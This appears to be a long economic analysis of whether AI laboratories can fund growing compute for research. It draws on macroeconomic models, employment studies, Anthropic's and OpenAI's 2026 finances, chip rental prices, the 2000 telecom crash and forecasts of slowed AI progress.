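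For an ordinary lender, an economy like this would be a pyramid scheme, but some owners may want more capital for its own sake. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its wealth as dividends and spend the money, but prefers to have the company build data centres. Trammell adds that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most, so in the long run they may own most of the wealth. Their wish to build more capital could then replace consumption as the reason to produce.

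This could sustain AI research for a very long time if such owners paid for the chips themselves. It would help a laboratory much less if it leased chips from lenders who want cash every month.

Demand for computing has also stayed strong so far. Patel notes that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips are now available. Buyers keep finding new uses for computing power. If they stopped, rental prices would probably fall, and owners would notice long before year six.

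### Too little saving

In all these stories, the economy saves more than it can invest. *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas summarises, has the opposite problem. Everything people produce gets sold, but automation leaves young people with too little money to save.

People in this model work and save when they are young, and live off their savings when they are old. Some workers write software, while others provide services that only humans can. Then software starts to last longer. At first programmers are in demand, because their work stays useful for longer. But as old programs pile up, companies have less reason to pay for new ones. Programmers move into the service jobs, wages fall, and young people save less. The next generation therefore has fewer machines to work with.

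In one simulation, people save a small part of their income and the share of software that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below where it began. Wages fall by 25% and the capital stock by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) likewise found in *Robots* that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and future generations when saving is low.

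In Imas's slump, an AI laboratory would find plenty of money to borrow but few customers. In *Robots Are Us*, investment is profitable but savings are scarce, so a laboratory would have to offer investors a higher return. That shortage would develop slowly, since each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, and it depends on owners spending most of what they gain. If owners save more than workers did, as Imas assumes, money for chips should be available.

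### What has happened to jobs so far

Employers have replaced far fewer workers than these models assume. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

Young people have fared worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other jobs, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Older workers had no comparable gap. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Some of it began before generative AI, and the gap shrinks when they account for education.

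*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find work, not because they lose their jobs more often. A report covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

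But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without a degree.

A result like this doesn't prove that AI has had no effect, because people still use AI for only a small part of their work. Employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI…*, asked whether the employment data could rule out that employers had cut enough jobs to match all of that saved time.

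If employers had done so, employment would have fallen by roughly 0.36% for each 1% of working time that people spent using AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated a well-known comparison by Yale's Budget Lab and couldn't rule out a fall of up to 0.39%, so even the most extreme response fits the data. Their calculation relies on several strong assumptions, such as the same response in every occupation, and a comparison between occupations can't detect job losses that affect all of them equally.

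Even that extreme response would reduce spending only slightly. Suppose employers cut jobs by 2% and the lost wages all went to owners. If wages are 60% of national income, and workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar while owners spend 40 cents, consumption would fall by about 0.6% of national income. That drop could hardly explain a funding problem at an AI laboratory.

The pattern also differs from CitriniResearch's scenario, where well-paid, experienced staff lose their jobs and stop spending. So far, the clearest losses are among people at the start of their careers, who have much less to spend. This could change quickly if AI took over more senior work, and we can't tell from hiring data from June 2026 whether it will.

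### How governments could restore spending

If lost wages started to hold back the economy, a central bank could cut interest rates. In the example from Fornaro and Wolf, this can turn the slump into a boom, though automation can raise inflation at first. Full employment requires lower real wages, and because employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead. Later, the interest rate that would keep everyone employed may fall below zero, but the central bank can't cut its rate that far.

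Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest taxing owners to subsidise employment. The subsidy would lower employers' costs, which would hold down inflation, and workers would have more to spend.

A government could also give people money directly. In Imas's first calculation, output stays at 100 if workers receive about 57% of all income in wages and transfers. To keep it there, the government has to move about 7% of national income from owners to workers if the labour share falls to 50%, and 52% if it falls to 5%. Taxes and benefits could move the smaller amount, but moving the larger one would amount to a different economic system.

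Imas prefers to spread ownership through a public fund that would hold shares in companies and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. People couldn't sell their stake. He argues that this would support demand without the disincentives of a tax. That is too optimistic unless the fund already exists, because someone has to pay for the shares. In the interview with Patel, Trammell separated the question of how to raise the money from the question of how to spread ownership. A government could raise the money with a broad tax, such as a consumption tax, then buy shares and hand them out.

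Such a fund would also take years to pay much. Imas told Patel that a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a certain level, would work from the day it became law. Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three US presidents, would rather keep people employed than compensate them for lost jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services.

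Governments may be slower to act if jobs disappear gradually. Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency and get a fast response, as the pandemic did. He worries more about gradual losses. American telephone operators lost their jobs to machines over about 20 years, and many ended up in worse-paid work without this being treated as an emergency. The current decline in hiring looks more like the gradual case.

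The effect of these policies on AI research would depend on the state of the economy and how the policies are funded. In a slump, an employment subsidy encourages investment because firms sell more. At full employment, the extra consumption makes the central bank raise interest rates, which would make data centres more expensive to finance. CitriniResearch's scenario includes a proposal to pay for transfers partly with a tax on the computing power that AI uses to serve customers. The transfers would give AI companies' customers more money to spend, but the tax would raise the price of AI or cut the profit on selling it. A laboratory that relies on those profits to fund research could end up with less money than before, even if the policy ended the slump.

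## Can AI companies' revenue keep up with their compute bills?

An AI company can run short of money even when the economy is booming and its sales are growing. It has to order compute one or two years before it knows how much customers will buy, and it must pay for that compute even if they buy less than expected. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers.

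### Ordering compute before the sales exist

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example of how overestimating growth could bankrupt the company, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic had begun the year with annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $10 billion, and its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To be ready, the company would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year well in advance and commit to paying for five years, $5 trillion in all. Amodei said "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" if revenue then came to only $800 billion.

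Growth could also turn out to be fivefold instead of tenfold, or arrive a year late. In billions of dollars a year, this is how each case compares with the compute bill at the end of 2027:

| What happens to revenue | Revenue | Compute bill | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold each year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Falls slightly short | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Grows fivefold each year | 250 | 1,000 | 750 |
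| Grows tenfold, but a year late | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

The $800 billion case is less serious than Amodei suggests, unless growth has stopped. If revenue were still growing fivefold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in about seven weeks, and the company would have to cover a shortfall of roughly $14 billion in the meantime. Starting from $250 billion, revenue would take about ten months to reach $1 trillion, and the shortfall would be about $400 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

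Amodei is more confident about the technology than about the sales. He has a hunch that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre is one or two years away. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or even five, though he doubts it would take that long. In his example, the compute contract lasts five years, so with a five-year lag the company would have paid the whole bill before most of the revenue arrived.

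Patel objected that a lab with such good AI wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could use the AI for more AI research. Amodei agreed that spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring some gain over spending $300 billion, but he didn't think the gain was worth risking bankruptcy. Uncertainty about when customers will buy can therefore limit research even at a company whose chief executive expects enormous demand.

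### How sales affect the chips left for research

Once a laboratory has its compute, the amount left for research depends on how much its customers use. In a simplified model that Amodei gave Patel, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it for customers. Each dollar of compute used for customers brings in three dollars. If demand differs from the plan, the results in billions of dollars are:

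| Compute used for customers | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 70 | −10 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 210 | 30 | 110 |

Compared with strong sales, weak sales give researchers more chips this year but fewer next year. The company in the top row has no profit to spend on more compute, and investors have just seen it misjudge its market.

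The extra research chips may not help much. Amodei thinks that raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% would improve a laboratory's models only slightly, because returns to compute diminish quickly. Patel wasn't convinced, since the returns on an extra genius could still be high. If automated researchers make research much more responsive to compute, a laboratory has more reason to use its chips for research rather than for customers, but it still needs revenue or investors to pay for them.

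### Why investors spend in steps

An investor can find out whether the last round of spending was worthwhile before paying for the next. Epoch AI argues that this takes longer as the rounds get larger, because a laboratory can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately but may have to wait years for a new chip factory:

| What limits the laboratory | Size of investment | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
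| Renting chips | Under $30 million | None |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to fund a tenfold increase in compute, see what the new AI earns, and then decide whether to fund the next one. If they paid for a thousandfold increase all at once and the returns were disappointing, they would waste an enormous amount of money. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold step adds about a year to the wait for more compute. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth of compute by around 2030. With the longer waits, it would take until about 2035.

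This may partly explain why real investment is so far below the $25 trillion that GATE's planner would have spent in 2025. By default, the model doesn't include the risk that AI won't pay off, though users can add it.

The waits could be shorter than Epoch AI expects. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes around two years. Investors might also learn to predict how much money a model will make before anyone sells it.

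Anthropic, at least, hasn't waited for each round to pay off. By autumn 2026 it had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its contracts with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are less binding than some of the others because they have a 90-day notice period (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

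### Why better AI might not earn more

Large companies are often slow to adopt even a good product. Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up easily, but a large company first has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks. Start-ups adopt new features many months earlier.

Patel suspects that people use slow adoption as an excuse when AI isn't good enough. A new AI worker can read all of a company's files in minutes, and the company can make copies of one it already trusts. Hiring a person is much more trouble, yet companies do it all the time. If Patel is right, slow sales are a sign of weak AI, and successful research would increase them. Amodei's view implies that some delay would remain however good the AI got. Weak AI and slow adoption probably both contribute, and it's impossible to tell from revenue figures alone how much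 each matters.

AI companies could also earn fairly little from extremely valuable discoveries, because much of the benefit may go to others. If AI discovers a cure for a disease, a drug company still has to test it, get it approved and manufacture it, which delays the income. The drug company then keeps part of that income, and patients get a benefit worth far more to them than they pay.

How far AI companies can raise prices above their costs depends on competition. Amodei expects three or four leading AI companies, as in cloud computing, because it costs so much to enter the market. In the Cournot model, a standard economic model of competition between a few firms, each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. Suppose the most any customer would pay is $100, demand falls steadily as the price rises, and each sale costs the seller $20. A single firm would then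 charge $60, three firms would charge $40, and nine would charge $28.

So a market with three laboratories can still be very profitable. Open-weight models make this less likely, because anyone can download them, run them on rented chips and sell access. When an open-weight model does a job well enough, customers can choose from many more than three sellers. A laboratory can charge much more than its costs only if customers need something that open-weight models can't do.

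Patel pointed out that AI labs have to keep improving their models to protect their margins. Automating AI research could make those margins either easier or harder to protect. Amodei conceded that if AI could build new AI by itself, that ability might spread throughout the economy and leave nobody with a lasting advantage. Automated research would then erode the profits that fund it, much as fast innovation shortens monopolies in some supply-side growth models.

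### When cheaper AI brings in more money

A price cut doesn't necessarily reduce revenue. If the price halves and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by 50%. But for research, it also matters why the price fell. Take a laboratory that earns $100 and spends $40 of it on compute for customers:

| What changes | Revenue | Compute for customers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 60 |
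| Price and cost per use halve, use triples | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Price and cost per use halve, use rises by half | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Only the price halves, use triples | 150 | 120 | 30 |

The second row is the good case, where better algorithms make AI cheaper to run and customers respond strongly. In the last row, a rival forces the laboratory to cut its price, but the laboratory's cost per use stays the same. Revenue rises as much as in the second row, but the laboratory has only half as much left over for research and everything else, so rising revenue alone doesn't show that a laboratory can afford more research.

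If demand for an AI company's models grows faster than the company can add chips, chip supply limits how much it can sell, as it did for Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The company then has no reason to cut prices, and a small drop in demand wouldn't reduce its revenue or its research budget.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

The filing for Anthropic's share sale gives the clearest picture of a leading laboratory's finances. These are the figures for 2026 in billions of dollars:

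| Quarter | Revenue | Increase over previous quarter | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 6.8 (144%) | 1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 5.4 (47%) | −0.6 |

In 2025, Anthropic lost nearly two dollars for each dollar of revenue, according to Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. By the third quarter of 2026, it was losing three cents per dollar. Its revenue that quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, which is hard to call weak demand. The company would have made a profit that quarter without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

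However, growth of 47% a quarter amounts to about 4.6-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that would ruin a company that had ordered compute for tenfold growth. Growth may also have slowed more sharply than the quarterly average suggests. Peck reports that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion in the second quarter, and third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, sales barely grew over the summer, but they may not be, since companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways.

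The accounts contain some evidence that Anthropic had ordered too little compute. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. A company with idle chips wouldn't normally do that. But the figure doesn't show how much of the extra compute went to customers and how much to research, so the slowdown could still come from weaker demand. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and other products may be close to saturation.

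Price competition explains only a little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If usage had been the same without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. This estimate doesn't count customers who moved to a cheaper rival.

Anthropic's operating margin also shrank, from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the expensive short-term compute. Its operating profit still rose slightly in dollars. Both measures exclude share-based pay and the donation charges.

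Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its current ones. Rijo reports that the $895.4 billion in commitments covers about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, which third-quarter revenue could support. But if half the total came due in the first five years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, more than its revenue at the current pace. Williams concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions.

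### Who Anthropic's customers are

About 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the year to September 2026. Together they paid at least $2.5 billion, which is at least 7% of the company's roughly $35 billion in revenue. If they paid $50 million each on average, their share would be more than a third. A company that depended so heavily on a few large customers could lose a lot of revenue if a handful of them cut their spending.

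Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly if customers decide to spend less. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the company's revenue comes from charging customers for the amount of text and other data its models process, with a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can cut spending as soon as their budgets run out, while Anthropic's compute contracts last for years.

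So far, customers have increased their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as they had a year earlier. This is strong evidence that customers wanted more AI at the prices they paid, but not that it made them more profitable. Bain's survey and the one Cunningham and colleagues cite both suggest that many companies had yet to see a payoff.

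Companies may keep raising their AI budgets for a year or two before they see results, particularly if they fear competitors will get ahead. If the results never come, AI companies' sales could fall abruptly. A few more quarters of customer retention figures would be better evidence of whether demand will last than another survey of managers' hopes.

### OpenAI depends more on investors

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts its 2025 spending at $34 billion, which is $2.60 for each dollar of revenue.

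The ratio of spending to revenue has since improved slightly, but the amounts have grown. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so it spent around $2.35 per dollar of revenue. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

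A laboratory can have losses like these even if each of its models is profitable. Amodei gave Patel the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train. The next year, it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But if the company is spending $10 billion on the next model by then, it loses $7 billion that year. It could stop the losses by not training a new model, but only until customers moved to a better one. OpenAI's losses therefore show mainly that its bills are growing quickly and that it can't pay them without investors.

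Investors have become harder to persuade, but OpenAI's trouble raising money looks more like a shortfall at one laboratory than a refusal to fund the whole industry. OpenAI has reduced its latest funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time, and its lack of a credit rating from the major agencies makes borrowing expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or more than $100 billion, according to Dina. Either figure shows that investors were still willing to put a lot of money into AI.

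Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic are rough, partly because Anthropic counts the cloud providers' share of its sales as revenue. Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue have also varied. It was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion below earlier media figures. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the difference to the method of calculation, not a collapse in sales.

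### What the largest technology companies are spending

In February, Amazon planned capital expenditure of $200 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). By October, these plans had risen to about $220 billion for Amazon, $205 billion for Alphabet and $145 billion for Meta, and Microsoft planned about $170 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). These companies evidently expect strong demand, but they could be wrong.

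The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means their capital expenditure exceeds the cash from their operations. A company in this position has to use savings or outside money to keep building at the same pace.

Raising money from outside investors can cost a company more than borrowing it directly. Meta used outside investors to fund most of its $30 billion Hyperion data centre, at an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than it would probably have paid on its own debt. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that this added more than $5 billion to the cost over the life of the deal (reported in Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*).

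In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, investment in American AI infrastructure totals $10.3 trillion through 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). By Peck's comparison, this share would be far larger than those of the booms that built America's highways, electric grid and telecom networks, and about 50% larger than that of the railroad boom.

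To earn a 10% return, the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years, or about 9% of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. Their revenue would have to grow about 34-fold to reach $3.7 trillion, or 80% a year for six years. The comparison is crude, because other companies sell AI too, and the two companies don't pass all their revenue on to data centre owners. Both are growing much faster than 80% a year now, but it would be harder to sustain that rate until AI revenue is almost a tenth of the economy.

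Peck also reports an analysis by the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, who found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large companies had spent since 2024 and what they had earned from AI. A boom can produce a large gap even if every investment is profitable. For example, suppose a company spends $100 a year on chips, and each year's chips bring in $30 a year for five years, starting the year after purchase. After three years, the company has spent $300 and earned $90, a gap of $210, although every $100 spent will eventually bring in $150.

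The gap becomes a problem if the chips wear out before the revenue arrives. According to Peck, the two economists calculated that AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple every year for a decade, starting next year. This can't be literally true, since tripling ten times would multiply revenue by about 59,000. They are much more convincing when they argue that AI companies can't wait decades for customers, as railway companies could, because a chip has a useful life of about five years. Cummings still expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not soon enough to justify the current spending.

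### The autumn fall in shares and chip rents

Investors started to lose patience in the autumn. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, fell by 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) gave several reasons, only some of which concerned customers. They included worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

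By late November, shares in the chip maker Nvidia had lost nearly half their value since their October high, but rents for its older H100 chips had risen by almost 60% over the year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). The rise in rents suggests that customers still wanted compute. Rents may have risen because tight credit made it harder to buy new chips, so more companies rented old ones.

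Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price on the first day of trading, even though American share indexes were at a seven-month low (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By early December, the shares had lost some of that value.

Then rents for newer chips began to fall. Prices for multi-year contracts on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，"大空头"伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. Some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out capacity they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

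The drop in chip rental prices is better evidence of weak demand than the fall in share prices, but it is still ambiguous. 财联社 attributes the drop partly to new American export controls, which left chips in the United States that would otherwise have gone abroad. It also mentions higher financing costs and delays in building data centres, which may lead a company to put off renting chips even if it has plenty of customers. Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its rents for small groups of chips, but said that prices for the large clusters used to train leading models were still rising.

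Lower chip rents could even help AI research for a while. If rents fell by 30% to 40%, the same budget would pay for 43% to 67% more chips. A laboratory with cash and few long contracts could expand its research during a glut. One that had signed five-year leases at the old prices would not benefit, and its rivals could undercut it. The companies that rent out the chips would earn less and probably order fewer new ones, so compute for research could become scarce a few years later.

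## How much delay a fall in funding would cause

If companies bought half as many AI chips next year as this year, they would probably still end the year with more computing power than they have now, because chips from earlier years keep working. A fall in spending therefore slows the growth of research compute long before it reduces the total.

### Chips that are already running

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and buys another 100 every year. Chips last about five years, so a fifth of the stock wears out each year. Next year's stock will be 100 + 100 − 20 = 180. If buyers halve their purchases, it will still be 130:

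| Yearly purchases | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 244 | 295 |
| 50 | 130 | 154 | 173 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 80 | 64 | 51 |

Purchases would have to fall by more than 80% before the stock shrank.

But laboratories would have much less computing power than they expect, because purchases have been rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If purchases in the example rose from 100 to 250, next year's stock would be 330 instead of 130.

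Sales grew even faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was before chip makers' share prices fell in the autumn, so it doesn't show whether buyers have cut their orders since.

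The real stock of chips is also younger than the one in the example. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about 62% of it was less than a year old. If capacity had grown at that rate for a long time and every chip lasted exactly five years, about 85% of it would still be running three years after purchases stopped. The remaining capacity would then shrink quickly.

A halt in chip purchases would affect automated researchers sooner than these figures suggest. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, largely because newer chips are better at that kind of work, so that extra gain would also stop without new chips.

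Most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The global stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold. In a slump, a laboratory that still had money could therefore keep expanding its compute for a while by renting chips from other companies.

Laboratories can also do more training with the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after investment slowed, if laboratories moved chips from other work to training. But those chips might well come from the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

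The other option is to train for longer. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that laboratories would reach around 2027. After that, it would be harder to make up for a fall in funding by training for longer.

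### What happened to telecom research after 2000

Telecom funding crashed in 2000, after companies had spent years building networks for internet traffic they thought was doubling every three or four months. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, it was doubling closer to once a year. Over four years, doubling every four months multiplies traffic by about 4,100, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16.

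Internet traffic also used only about a tenth of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997, so total demand grew fourfold over the next four years. Capacity grew about 500-fold, because companies had five times as many miles of fibre and equipment that could send 100 times as much data through each fibre. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, 2003) add that new technology and regulation had made the market very hard to forecast, which is also true of AI.

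The price of fiber-optic capacity fell sharply. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by mid-2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. At that 85% discount, a customer with half the budget could buy more than three times as much capacity as in 1999. Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported that the price of a data contract between New York and London fell to a sixth of its earlier level during 2001.

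The famous figure of 95% idle fibre exaggerates the glut because, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains, companies had laid spare fibre to leave room for growth. But the article also cites an estimate that traffic was only 5% to 15% of what the internet's main lines could carry when fully equipped, so the surplus was still very large.

AT&T's support for research also fell, from close to $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Venture capital for telecom fell by almost 90% in two years, from nearly $5 billion a quarter to about $560 million, and was still near that level in 2006.

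This happened even though total revenue from telecom services kept rising, as Odlyzko points out. By then, equipment makers did much of the industry's research, and their customers based capital spending on how fast revenue was growing. This is the accelerator effect again, and in this case it did affect research.

The crash can't explain all of the decline. The former Bell laboratories had been moving away from long-term research since the breakup of the American telephone monopoly in 1984. Industry researchers wrote about 70% of the papers in a leading communications journal in 1970 and about 7% in 2003, and most of that period came before the crash. The National Research Council thought the full effect of the cuts had not yet appeared by 2006, because companies were still using discoveries from earlier decades.

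AI laboratories would get more out of a glut than telecom researchers did, because AI research needs cheap compute, whereas cheap bandwidth doesn't help much with inventing a better laser. Rents could also fall a long way before owners switched anything off, because running a finished data centre costs little compared with building it.

But the bargain wouldn't last as long as a cable does, because AI chips would have to be put to use within a few years. Even fibre can become obsolete. Odlyzko's *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023) gives his impression that companies never used much of the fibre they laid around 2000, because better fibre came along. They sometimes pulled the new fibre through the empty ducts.

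AI hasn't had a glut nearly this large. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns of a possible shortage instead, especially for AI agents that have to process a lot of text at once. The recent surplus of servers makes a shortage less certain. A discussion on the writer Benjamin Todd's blog points out that share prices can fall without chip purchases falling too. Compute investment would have to drop significantly and stay down to slow AI by much.

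### A forecast in years

How long the delay might be is the subject of work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. Their model has three parts:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
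2. Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, and compute is the only input that limits how many they can run.
3. Better algorithms get harder to find, so algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing.

Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at roughly constant rates for years. If the model is right, this means that

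growth of the time horizon = c × growth of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Each doubling of compute raised the time horizon by about 37%, and this held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute. The gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

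For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own plans for compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute would keep growing at about its past rate until around 2028, then more slowly. These are the delays compared with the old trend:

| Tasks that AI can complete | Delay |
|---|---|
| One week long, 50% success | 2 years |
| One month long, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
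| One month long, 80% success | 7 years |

These are long delays for a scenario in which nothing goes wrong. OpenAI would simply be spending what it planned to spend.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the work is left when the slowdown starts. A calculation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, helps illustrate this. At one doubling every 218 days, AI with a time horizon of 39 minutes needs eight doublings, or 4.8 years, to reach a horizon of one month of work. If the growth rate halves at the start, it takes 9.6 years. If the rate halves after the first four doublings, it takes 7.2 years.

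Whitfill and colleagues also tried two changes to their model. In the first, human researchers help to find algorithms, and the number of researchers keeps growing during the slowdown. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the second, the returns to training compute diminish, as they seemed to for the largest Llama and Qwen models. The delay for week-long tasks then rises from two years to seven, which makes the estimate a poor basis for planning.

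The dates are also outdated. The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but since 2023 the doubling time has been closer to four months. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute had recently been tripling each year.

A more basic limitation is that the model assumes only compute limits research, so automated researchers can't speed it up and a software loop is impossible. That is hard to reconcile with the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic and didn't attribute to faster growth in training compute. Faster growth in compute for experiments might explain the doubling, but if it doesn't, the model already leaves out something important.

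### Do algorithms slow down too?

According to the earlier METR paper, limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because laboratories would invest more in algorithms to compensate. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, laboratories can't compensate this way, because algorithmic progress slows as well.

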